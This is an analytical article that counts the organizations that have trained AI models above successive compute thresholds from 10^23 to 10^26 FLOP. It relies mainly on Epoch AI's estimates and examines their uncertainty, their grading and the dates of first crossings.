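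1,024 chips × 2.59 million seconds × (1.23 × 10^14) × 0.33 = 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

At 30% utilization, the result is 9.8 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the threshold. Google would probably still count for 2020 because of a 2.3-billion-parameter translation model that took 235.5 core-years to train. The comment's inputs for this model multiply to 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, although the comment gives 2.6 × 10^22 because of an arithmetic error. With Epoch AI's chip speed, the figure is about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

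Since the census, the two AlphaGo models from 2017 seem to have been no longer listed above 10^23 FLOP in Epoch AI's file. In June 2025, a chart of yearly releases from Our World in Data still started in 2017. By September, Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2017* (2025) had data only from 2019, although a running total that included the two models would have to start in 2017. By April 2026, Our World in Data had changed the title to *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019*.

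Our World in Data gives no reason for the change. Epoch AI may have changed how it counts compute for systems that learn by playing against themselves. It now lists AlphaZero, a related DeepMind system from December 2017, at only 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP on 5,064 chips. That is very little for so many chips, so the figure probably excludes most of the compute used to play games. Counting the AlphaGo models the same way could put them well below the threshold.

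A series that starts in 2019 also suggests that Epoch AI has added a model from that year, possibly DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. The estimate for AlphaStar in the LessWrong comment is 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP, based on the assumption that 12 agents each trained for 44 days on 32 TPU v3 boards. A board holds several chips, so if each agent used 32 chips instead of 32 boards, the total would be 5.9 × 10^22 FLOP, below the 10^23 threshold.

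None of this changes the number of organizations much. If AlphaStar replaces the AlphaGo models, DeepMind is still first, but two years later, and the cumulative count at the end of 2020 is still three. If all of DeepMind's game-playing systems are excluded, the count at the end of 2020 is two, and DeepMind enters the count in December 2021 with its language model Gopher. The count at the end of 2021 is at least nine in either case.

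### 2021 to 2023 above 10^23 FLOP

Six organizations joined in 2021, all with models similar to GPT-3. The Israeli company AI21 Labs released Jurassic-1, and South Korea's LG announced EXAONE. Microsoft and NVIDIA jointly trained Megatron-Turing NLG, and Baidu worked with Peng Cheng Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, to train ERNIE 3.0 Titan. Counting each partnership as one developer would reduce the six newcomers to four.

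A finished model can be missing from the counts for a year before it is published, as Gopher was. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Rethink Priorities' set of case studies of nine models similar to GPT-3, puts Gopher's completion in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3's publication. DeepMind published it a year later. Counting by the end of training would therefore add DeepMind to 2020. Meta had a shorter delay with OPT-175B, which it finished training in January 2022 and released in May. Rethink Priorities considers OPT-175B the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3, 23 months after the original.

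Meta is the only newcomer found for 2022. The annual count fell from eight to four, probably because of the cutoff at 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. *Compute-intensive models* lists 11 models from 2022 above that cutoff, while the census lists 21 above 10^23 FLOP, so about ten must lie between 10^23 FLOP and the cutoff. Six of the 11 are Google's, and four of those six are the language model PaLM and versions of it that Google trained further.

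The tally of 29 organizations excludes Hugging Face, which was among the five leading organizations in the census, because none of its models reaches the cutoff of 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The tally also misses developers in Russia, Germany, Japan and Finland that the census includes. Some of their models may date from early 2024, but the true number of organizations at the end of 2023 was very likely above 30.

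In 2023 at least 19 organizations crossed 10^23 FLOP for the first time. Twelve of them also passed 10^24 that year. The other seven were Baichuan, 01.AI, Huawei, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University, BioMap and Tigerobo. Tsinghua and BioMap crossed 10^23 with a joint protein model, and Shanghai AI Laboratory with InternLM, which it developed with SenseTime.

A run of this size no longer needed an exceptional cluster. Huawei trained PanGu-Σ on 512 of its own Ascend 910 chips for 100 days, which Epoch AI converts to 4.7 × 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, the cluster would have passed 10^23 FLOP in about three weeks. Meta trained LLaMA-65B on 2,048 NVIDIA A100 chips for about 21 days, using 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

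These counts exclude organizations that only fine-tuned someone else's model. This leaves out the University of Washington, which fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-65B into Guanaco-65B in a day on a single chip. It also leaves out McGill University and the Montreal institute Mila, which worked with Meta on BlenderBot 3, a fine-tuned version of OPT-175B.

The Chinese company Tigerobo made TigerBot-70B by training Meta's Llama 2-70B on another 300 billion tokens. This additional training took 6 × 70 billion × 300 billion ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, so Tigerobo counts at the 10^23 threshold even without Meta's share. The model's total is 1.02 × 10^24 FLOP, but most of that compute went into Meta's training of Llama 2, so Tigerobo does not count at 10^24.

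### The first organizations above 10^24 FLOP

The cutoff no longer limits the count at 10^24 FLOP, so the count can include every organization with a compute figure in *Compute-intensive models*. It still omits developers whose compute Epoch AI had not estimated by March 2025. The table below lists each organization's first model above 10^24 FLOP through the end of 2023.

| First crossing | Organization | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence label |
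|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Google | FLAN 137B | 2.0 × 10^24 | Confident |
| October 2021 | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Megatron-Turing NLG 530B | 1.2 × 10^24 | none |
| December 2021 | LG | EXAONE 1.0 | 1.7 × 10^24 | Speculative |
| December 2021 | Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | 1.04 × 10^24 | Confident |
| November 2022 | OpenAI | GPT-3.5 | 2.6 × 10^24 | Speculative |
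| April 2023 | SenseTime | SenseChat | 3.9 × 10^24 | Speculative |
| June 2023 | Inflection AI | Inflection-1 | 1.0 × 10^24 | Speculative |
| July 2023 | Anthropic | Claude 2 | 3.9 × 10^24 | Speculative |
| August 2023 | Mianbi Intelligence | Luca 2.0 | 1.2 × 10^24 | Unverified |
| September 2023 | Technology Innovation Institute | Falcon-180B | 3.8 × 10^24 | Confident |
| September 2023 | Tencent | Hunyuan | 1.2 × 10^24 | Confident |
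| September 2023 | Amazon | Titan | 4.8 × 10^24 | Likely |
| October 2023 | KT | Mi:dm 200B | 1.2 × 10^24 | Confident |
| November 2023 | vivo | BlueLM 175B | 1.05 × 10^24 | Confident |
| November 2023 | xAI | Grok-1 | 2.9 × 10^24 | Likely |
| November 2023 | Alibaba | Qwen-72B | 1.3 × 10^24 | Confident |
| December 2023 | XVERSE Technology | XVERSE-65B-2 | 1.25 × 10^24 | Confident |

The resulting counts are:

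| Year | Annual count | Cumulative count |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2020 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 6 | 6 |
| 2022 | 2 | 7 |
| 2023 | 14 | 19 |

Counting Tigerobo would raise the last row to 15 and 20.

The annual count fell in 2022, when only Google and OpenAI released models above the threshold. Of the six organizations from 2021, only Google has another pre-2024 model above 10^24 FLOP in the table. But the drop may not be real, because all four of the 2021 estimates are doubtful.

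Epoch AI's compute estimate for Google's FLAN is probably too high. It assumes that the 137-billion-parameter model trained on all 2.49 trillion tokens in the text collection Google described, but the model may have trained on fewer. BIG-G, a Google model with the same number of parameters and a similar design, had 2.8 trillion tokens available, but Epoch AI calculated from its training steps that it used only 681 billion. If FLAN's base model trained on a similar number, its compute was about 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

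Epoch AI records 1.17 × 10^24 FLOP for Megatron-Turing NLG. The usual formula gives 8.6 × 10^23 for the model's 530 billion parameters and 270 billion training tokens, and Epoch AI's notes include this lower figure from another source. For ERNIE 3.0 Titan, Epoch AI inferred the number of tokens from the size of the text files, and the resulting compute estimate is only 4% above the threshold. The estimate for EXAONE depends partly on a guess about how LG processed 250 million images. When LG announced EXAONE, it also said the 300-billion-parameter version was still in training.

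Google's PaLM, from April 2022, is the first well-documented model above 10^24 FLOP. Google reported the number of chips, the training hours and the utilization, which give 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and counting operations gives the same result. If none of the 2021 models passed 10^24 FLOP, Google was the only organization above the threshold until OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in November 2022, and the cumulative count at the end of 2023 is 14 instead of 19.

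The increase in 2023 doesn't depend on any single estimate, because twelve organizations crossed the threshold for the first time that year, nine of them between late August and early December. Good evidence supports some of the estimates. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research institute in the United Arab Emirates, published a total for Falcon-180B that agrees with the formula's result. For Amazon's Titan, counting operations gives 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the hardware method, based on 13,760 A100 chips running for 48 days, gives 5.3 × 10^24.

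Other entries are little more than guesses. For SenseChat, Epoch AI assumed that SenseTime had used its entire computing cluster for 30 days. For Luca 2.0, it started from a parameter count of 100 billion and assumed 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb. Without the two companies that trained these models, the annual count for 2023 would be 12. The figure for Inflection-1 is also weak because the notes give only an upper limit of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, but Inflection AI would still count for that year because it also trained the much larger Inflection-2.

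Six of the 12 newcomers are no more than 30% above the threshold: Alibaba, KT, Mianbi, Tencent, vivo and XVERSE. Baichuan and Meta are just below it. Meta's absence is more surprising, because it was among the leaders in the census by number of models. Its largest training run of 2023 was Llama 2-70B. Meta passed 10^24 in January 2024, when it released Code Llama-70B, a version of Llama 2 trained on another trillion tokens. By then OpenAI had passed 10^25 with GPT-4.

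## 2023 to mid-2025: twelve organizations above 10^25 FLOP

By June 2025, twelve organizations had announced a model trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Three had done so by the end of 2023 and eleven by the end of 2024. These counts come from grouping Epoch AI's list of 33 models at this scale by developer. The newest models on the list date from spring 2025, and Epoch AI's summary of it describes the position in June of that year, so the counts omit any organization that crossed the threshold later.

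| Period | Organizations with a new model on the list | Annual count | Cumulative count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Google, Inflection AI, OpenAI | 3 | 3 |
| 2024 | Anthropic, Aramco, ByteDance, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Mistral AI, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI | 11 | 11 |
| January to June 2025 | Anthropic, Google, Huawei, OpenAI, xAI | 5 | 12 |

Three developers account for most of the 33 models, with eight from OpenAI, six from Google and five from Anthropic. Inflection AI, Meta, Mistral AI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI have two each. Huawei, NVIDIA, TikTok's owner ByteDance and the Saudi state oil company Aramco have one each, so a mistake about a single model could remove any of these four from the count of organizations.

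About a dozen of the 33 models came out in the first half of 2025, but Huawei was the only new developer among them. Delays in adding less prominent models to the data may explain some of the slowdown in new developers.

### How Epoch AI found the models

Epoch AI began with seven developers that it knew had enough chips for a training run of this size: ByteDance, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. It reviewed all their recent releases and briefly checked other developers of notable models. Six of the seven ended up on the list. Microsoft did not, although it helped train one of the first models estimated above 10^24 FLOP.

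To find less obvious candidates, Epoch AI reviewed scores on common tests of knowledge, mathematics and science, along with two public leaderboards, Chatbot Arena and HELM. It looked for any model that did at least as well as the weakest of GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Google's Gemini Ultra. For Chinese developers, it used two more leaderboards, CompassRank and CompassArena, and a model only had to beat others known to have been trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, such as Meta's Llama 3-70B. Epoch AI also checked the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face. It then estimated the compute of each candidate.

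This search should work well for developers that publish scores or let people download their models. It would probably miss a large model that scored badly, or one that a company built for its own staff and never mentioned. Aramco's model is not open to the public, and the record for it in *Compute-intensive models* cites a news article, so Epoch AI seems to have learned of it from the press. Other companies may have trained similar models without telling reporters.

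Amazon is a more specific worry because its Titan model had reached about half the threshold by September 2023, but Amazon is not among the seven developers whose releases Epoch AI reviewed in full.

Epoch AI also looked for audio, biology and game-playing models at this scale and found none. All twelve organizations therefore qualify through a language model, although OpenAI and Google also have video models on the list.

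### The first crossings

The table gives each organization's earliest model on the list. It shows two grades because Epoch AI graded the estimates on the list separately from the records in its database. The database grades come from *Compute-intensive models*, which predates Huawei's model.

| First crossing | Organization | Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Basis | Grade on the list | Database label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
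| March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Chips and training time, from second-hand reports | Low-precision | Speculative |
| November 2023 | Inflection AI | Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Developer's rounded total | High-precision | Confident |
| December 2023 | Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | Test scores and hardware | Low-precision | Speculative |
| January 2024 | Zhipu AI | GLM-4 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Disclosed tokens, guessed parameters | High-precision | Likely |
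| February 2024 | Mistral AI | Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | Training cost | Low-precision | Likely |
| March 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | Test scores | Low-precision | Speculative |
| March 2024 | Aramco | Metabrain | 1.05 × 10^25 | Parameters and "data points" from press reports | Low-precision | Likely |
| June 2024 | NVIDIA | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | Disclosed parameters and tokens | High-precision | Confident |
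| July 2024 | Meta | Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Developer's total, parameters and tokens | High-precision | Confident |
| August 2024 | xAI | Grok-2 | 3.0 × 10^25 | Company statements about relative compute | High-precision | Confident |
| October 2024 | ByteDance | Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 | Parameters and data from an online post | High-precision | Speculative |
| Spring 2025 | Huawei | Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens | High-precision | none |

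Most of the dates are reliable or off by too little to matter. For example, the database dates GLM-4 to 17 January 2024, while TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Launches Domestic Large Model GLM-4 to Rival OpenAI* reports that the company unveiled it on Tuesday of that week, the 16th.

The two crossings at the end of 2023 are less clear, because both companies announced their models before the public could use them. Google announced Gemini Ultra on 6 December, while it was still fine-tuning the model, and promised broad access early the next year (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023, *Introducing Gemini*). The public got access on 8 February 2024, when Google launched a paid service that included the model (Hsiao, 2024, *Bard becomes Gemini*).

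Inflection AI announced on 22 November 2023 that it had finished training Inflection-2, but the model needed further steps before it could power Pi, the company's chatbot. It's unclear whether Pi's users had it by the end of the year. Counting only publicly available models could therefore leave OpenAI as the only organization above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023. The same rule would remove only Aramco from the count at the end of 2024.

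Google may also have crossed the threshold earlier than December. Epoch AI estimates that Google's PaLM 2, released in May 2023, was trained with 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP, based on leaked parameter and token counts. If the true figure were 37% higher, Google would have crossed the threshold seven months earlier, before Inflection AI. The count for the end of 2023 would still be three.

On 8 March 2024, Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, listed Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5, Mistral Large and Inflection-2.5 as being in GPT-4's class. By his reckoning, GPT-4 had been alone in that class a month earlier. He was judging ability rather than compute, but all four models are on Epoch AI's list.

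### Organizations that disclosed the inputs

The evidence is strongest for Meta, NVIDIA and Huawei, because Epoch AI could calculate the compute of each company's model from its parameters and training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was trained with almost four times the threshold compute.

For Nemotron-4 340B, the calculation is:

6 × 340 billion × 9 trillion = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

NVIDIA also reported training on up to 6,144 H100 chips at 41% to 42% utilization. At that rate the run would have taken about 12 weeks, which is plausible.

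Huawei's Pangu Ultra is only about 10% above the threshold. A margin that small would normally be a concern, but the inputs to the compute estimate are good, and Huawei also published a comparison of the model's compute with that of other models.

### Organizations that Epoch AI had to infer

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral AI published neither their total training compute nor enough detail to calculate it. For the first three, this probably doesn't change the count of organizations.

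Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which suggests a chance of around one in ten that the model fell short of 10^25. If it did, OpenAI probably still crossed the threshold in November 2023 with GPT-4 Turbo, which Epoch AI estimates at 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP based on the model's test scores. The estimate for Gemini Ultra is rough, but it is five times the threshold, so it could be far too high and Google would still be above the threshold.

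The evidence for Anthropic's first crossing is weaker. The compute estimate for Claude 3 Opus is based on test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so the true figure could be 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. But Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which is about what a run of that size costs. If Claude 3 Opus was below the threshold, Anthropic first crossed it three months later, still in 2024.

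It is unclear whether Mistral AI passed 10^25 FLOP. In its notes on Mistral Large, Epoch AI starts from a report that the company spent less than 20 million euros on training, and treats that limit as the actual cost. At 1.90 euros an hour, 20 million euros pays for 10.5 million hours on H100 chips, which produce 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% utilization. If Mistral AI spent less than 17.8 million euros, the result drops below the threshold. But 30% is at the low end of the usual range, and 40% would give 1.5 × 10^25.

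Mistral Large 2, from July 2024, offers a second way in. Epoch AI estimates it at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, using its test scores, what is known about the company's chips and the likely increase over the first model. Mistral AI disclosed that it has 123 billion parameters, which allows a check:

| Training tokens | Where the number comes from | Compute of Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6 trillion | Needed to reach the threshold | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
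| 15.6 trillion | Llama 3.1-405B, released a day earlier | 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 29 trillion | Implied by Epoch AI's estimate | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The last figure looks high for the time, since Alibaba used 18 trillion tokens for its Qwen2.5 models, which came out two months later. Still, Mistral AI would have passed the threshold with only as much text as Meta used, so it more likely belongs on the list than not.

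### High grades for weak evidence

Three of the estimates that Epoch AI graded high-precision depend on much less than the grade implies.

Epoch AI based its estimate for xAI's Grok-2 on Grok-3, whose compute it estimated from the size of xAI's cluster and the length of the run. It also used two statements by xAI, that Grok-3 took around 15 times as much compute as Grok-2 and that Grok-2 took more than GPT-4. Dividing the Grok-3 estimate by 15 gives about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the 3.0 × 10^25 on the list. An error in the Grok-3 estimate or in xAI's rounded ratio would carry over to Grok-2, but the listed figure is three times the threshold. The date xAI crossed the threshold is also a little uncertain, because Epoch AI puts Grok-1.5, from March 2024, just below it at 9.3 × 10^24. That figure is only the geometric mean of Epoch AI's figures for Grok-1 and Grok-2.

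Zhipu AI disclosed that it trained its GLM-4 models on ten trillion tokens but did not give their size. Epoch AI used 200 billion parameters, which was someone else's unsourced guess. Zhipu AI's earlier ChatGLM had 130 billion, and the company's paper implies that GLM-4 is larger. At 130 billion parameters, GLM-4 would have used 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and it would need about 167 billion to reach the threshold. Epoch AI estimates from test scores that the company's GLM-4-Plus, from August 2024, used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would stay above the threshold even if the estimate were 2.2 times too high. Zhipu AI probably belongs in the count for 2024, though perhaps not from January.

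ByteDance's inclusion depends on one model, Doubao-pro. The inputs for its compute estimate come from a post on Xueqiu, a Chinese website for investors. According to the post, ByteDance was training models with 500 billion and 800 billion parameters, and used about a tenth of some 500 terabytes of data. Epoch AI took the smaller model, converted that tenth to 8.35 trillion tokens and estimated 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

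The post describes the 500-billion-parameter model as still in training, so the Doubao-pro that ByteDance offered in October 2024 may have been a different model. A model with fewer than 200 billion parameters trained on the same data would fall below the threshold. The database's label, "Speculative", describes this estimate much better than "high-precision" does. ByteDance clearly had the chips for such a run, but there is little evidence that it had completed one by then.

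### Inflection-2.5, Metabrain and Llama 4 Behemoth

Inflection AI's place in the 2024 count depends on Inflection-2.5, and the company's own description seems to put that model below the threshold. According to Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (2024), training took 40% as much compute as GPT-4, which is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI instead lists 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, reasoning that Inflection-2.5 outperforms Inflection-2 and so must have used at least as much compute.

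That reasoning is not very strong, because better data or methods can improve a model without more compute. It would be stronger if Inflection AI had made Inflection-2.5 by training Inflection-2 further, since the new model's total compute would then include the earlier run. The company calls Inflection-2.5 an upgraded model but does not say how it made the upgrade.

The 40% is also difficult to interpret because, as Willison pointed out at the time, GPT-4's training compute did not seem to be public. If Inflection AI had in mind a higher figure for GPT-4 of at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within Epoch AI's interval, both its statement and Epoch AI's entry could be right. If Inflection-2.5 was below the threshold, the annual count for 2024 falls to ten, but the cumulative count stays at eleven because of Inflection-2.

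Aramco has the weakest case of the twelve. Nadig (2024), in *Saudi Aramco unveils industry’s first generative AI model*, reported that Metabrain had 250 billion parameters and that Aramco had trained it on seven trillion data points from more than 90 years of company history. AGBI's *Aramco launches world’s first industrial AI model* (2024) gives the same numbers. Epoch AI treats each data point as a token:

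6 × 250 billion × 7 trillion = 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 5% above the threshold, and Aramco's "data points" could just as well be sensor readings as tokens. Middle East AI News' later report *Aramco training over 6000 AI developers* (2025) supports Epoch AI's interpretation that they are tokens. It describes seven trillion tokens of public and internal data, which is easier to believe than seven trillion tokens from company files alone.

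However, Ismail (2025) reports in *Aramco develops AI model to redefine the future of energy* that the Metabrain model employees were using had only seven billion parameters. Training a model of that size on seven trillion tokens would have taken 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a thirtieth of the threshold. Ismail may have confused the number of parameters with the number of tokens, or Aramco may have given its staff a smaller version.

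There is no hardware evidence to resolve the question either, as Epoch AI's record doesn't list the chips used. At 40% utilization, a run of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP would have needed about 3,400 H100s for three months. Aramco could have paid for that, but it had never announced a generative model before, and this would have been one of the largest training runs in the world. Without Aramco, the cumulative count is ten at the end of 2024 and eleven by June 2025.

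Epoch AI puts the unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. It grades the estimate high-precision, which can only refer to the inputs, which show how much compute the run would take if Meta finished it. Behemoth does not change the cumulative count, because Meta had already crossed the threshold with Llama 3.1-405B. The 2025 count of five excludes Meta, because Meta had not released Behemoth and has no other model from that year on the list. Including Behemoth would raise the count to six.

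### From 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP

Training a model above 10^24 FLOP was not a good predictor of which organizations would pass 10^25. Of the 19 organizations above the lower threshold at the end of 2023, only six are among the twelve: Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. The other 13, including Alibaba, Amazon, Baidu, Microsoft and Tencent, had no model on the list by mid-2025. Some may have been close, as Alibaba was with Qwen2.5-72B.

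The organizations that did make the step often made it quickly.

| Organization | First model above 10^24 FLOP | First model at 10^25 FLOP or more | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5, November 2022 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 4 |
| Inflection AI | Inflection-1, June 2023 | Inflection-2, November 2023 | 5 |
| Meta | Code Llama-70B, January 2024 | Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | 6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, July 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 8 |
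| xAI | Grok-1, November 2023 | Grok-2, August 2024 | 9 |

Google took longer, about 20 months from PaLM to Gemini Ultra. The short gaps partly reflect how little is known about the earlier models. For instance, Inflection AI said Inflection-1 used about 4% of GPT-4's compute, which would put Inflection-1 at only 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

### A second count from April 2025

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts the number of publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP at approximately 30 in April 2025. The paper cites Epoch AI for this figure, so it does not independently confirm Epoch AI's count of 33. The small difference is consistent with the paper using an earlier version of the same list. Three of the 33 models, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Veo 3, came out in May 2025, after the paper.

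Their paper is more useful for showing how few developers worked at this scale. Using Epoch AI's notable models, Kumar and Manning calculate that the models released in 2023 took 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP to train in total. The four 2023 models on the 10^25 list, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra, took 1.03 × 10^26, so three organizations account for about three quarters of the year's recorded training compute. The true share was probably a little lower, because the notable subset leaves out many smaller models.

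## Mid-2025 to December 2026: counting above 10^26 FLOP with little disclosure

By December 2026, there was solid public evidence that one organization, Elon Musk's xAI, had trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI and Anthropic had probably done so too. Google very likely had, but no public estimate confirms it. These counts combine Epoch AI's estimates for individual models with the developers' statements.

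| Evidence accepted | Organizations | Cumulative count |
|---|---|---|
| A well-supported estimate far above the threshold | xAI | 1 |
| Any estimate above the threshold on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list | Anthropic, xAI | 2 |
| The same, plus the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | 3 |
| The same, plus inference from Google's earlier models and resources | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | 4 |

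Epoch AI knows of no model above the threshold before 2025, so the count for every earlier year is zero. The crossings in the first three rows all fall between February and May 2025. There is so little evidence about models released since then that nobody outside the companies can produce a reliable count for 2026.

### xAI

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI identifies it as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. The estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 draws on the length of the training run, the hardware xAI had, and statements by the company and by Musk. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilization, 100,000 H100 chips would need about four and a half months for a run of that size. The estimate could be four times too high and xAI would still be above the threshold.

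Grok 4 came out later in 2025. In a September 2026 summary, Epoch AI still lists it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Transformer mentions suggestions that xAI had completed a 10^27 FLOP run, but calls them dubious and notes that other estimates are closer to 10^26. xAI belongs in the count whichever estimate is right.

Epoch AI's summary covers only known models. It also says that training compute for frontier language models grows roughly fivefold a year. At that rate, someone would have trained a model with about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026, so either growth slowed sharply or larger runs took place that outsiders couldn't measure. The summary may also be partly out of date, since it says the database contains 3,200 models, but the total had passed 3,700 by November.

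Epoch AI's list of leading developers in the same summary includes "SpaceXAI", presumably xAI under a new name. A count based on names alone could include the company twice.

### OpenAI and the smaller run for GPT-5

OpenAI is counted above 10^26 FLOP because of GPT-4.5, which it released in the same month as Grok 3. Hardware-based estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute range from 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI inferred a lower figure of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP from test scores, but the hardware estimates are better evidence.

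GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, adds little to the count, because Epoch AI believes it used less training compute than GPT-4.5. According to Transformer, each earlier GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern.

One reason it didn't was a shortage of chips. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000, probably more. The arithmetic bears this out:

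10^27 ÷ (200,000 chips × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 12.6 million seconds, or 146 days

That assumes H100s and 16-bit numbers. To finish in three months, OpenAI would have needed about 325,000 chips. But it also needed chips to run experiments and to answer users' questions, which took 44% of its compute by one estimate. In You's view, tying up around half of the company's GPUs for three months on one model would have been "pretty irresponsible".

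The other reason was that OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with comparatively little compute. Epoch AI thinks the company concentrated on scaling up post-training, which gave large gains at that point. OpenAI could have waited a year for enough chips to scale up pre-training as well, but it was under pressure from competitors to release something better sooner.

This evidence doesn't show whether GPT-5 was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If GPT-4.5 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, GPT-5 could have used half as much and still be well above the threshold, but if GPT-4.5 used 1.2 × 10^26, a modest reduction would put GPT-5 below it.

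Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The total compute used to develop GPT-5, including experiments, was therefore probably higher than for GPT-4.5. An organization's total compute can grow while its largest training run shrinks, and a count based on thresholds will not show that growth.

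Epoch AI also expected the next flagship, GPT-6, to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released models up to GPT-6.2 Astra without publishing their training compute. If Epoch AI's prediction about GPT-6 was right, OpenAI belongs in the annual count for 2026 at this threshold.

### Anthropic's statement of 4 December 2026

Until December 2026, the main reason to place Anthropic above 10^26 FLOP was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Epoch AI lists it at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and grades the figure speculative. Epoch AI reasons from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it thinks took 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Opus 4 is larger and almost certainly took more, so Epoch AI's notes suggest a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is 10^26, so on this evidence alone, Opus 4 is about as likely to have passed the threshold as not.

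Then Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made an unusual disclosure on X. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports him saying that people tend to overestimate the compute Anthropic needs. He said most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of what AI can do, and many took far less.

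In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong user backslashN (2026) summarizes McCandlish as saying that Anthropic's frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size and compute of large models, replies that McCandlish's claim was about "Most of the Claude models we released this year". This is a weaker claim, because small models also count toward "most". It would still be true if Anthropic had trained its few largest models with well over 10^26 FLOP, as long as at least some of the models that advanced the frontier were below 10^26.

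McCandlish's figure includes post-training, according to backslashN, who cites a clarification on X. This is consistent with Epoch AI's definition of training compute. It's less clear how Anthropic counts compute for a model it made by further training an older one. Epoch AI would include the older model's compute, which would give a higher estimate than counting the latest run alone.

An organization needs only one model above a threshold to count, so McCandlish's statement about most models doesn't rule out Anthropic. If anything, it suggests that Anthropic does count. McCandlish was arguing that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses capable models, and "all" would have supported that argument better than "most". The likeliest reason for choosing "most" is that at least one Claude model from 2026 is above the threshold. Nesov thinks that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26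 FLOP, and that Claude Opus 5.5 probably did too. Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly 5.0, would then be among the models below the threshold.

The statement doesn't cover Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, but it makes the estimate of that model's training compute look weaker. Epoch AI based the estimate partly on the assumption that Opus 4 was similar in scale to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. If Anthropic could push the frontier in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, its best model of a year earlier may not have needed that much either. Anthropic could then have first crossed the threshold in 2026 instead of May 2025, which would lower the count for 2025 without changing the cumulative count at the end of 2026.

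#### What the statement did to outside estimates

Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in pre-training. After McCandlish's statement, he worked out which of his assumptions would have to change for the total to be about a quarter of that. The table lists his inputs, and the last two rows are calculated from them with the 6ND formula.

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
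|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Hardware, in H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Pre-training compute | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

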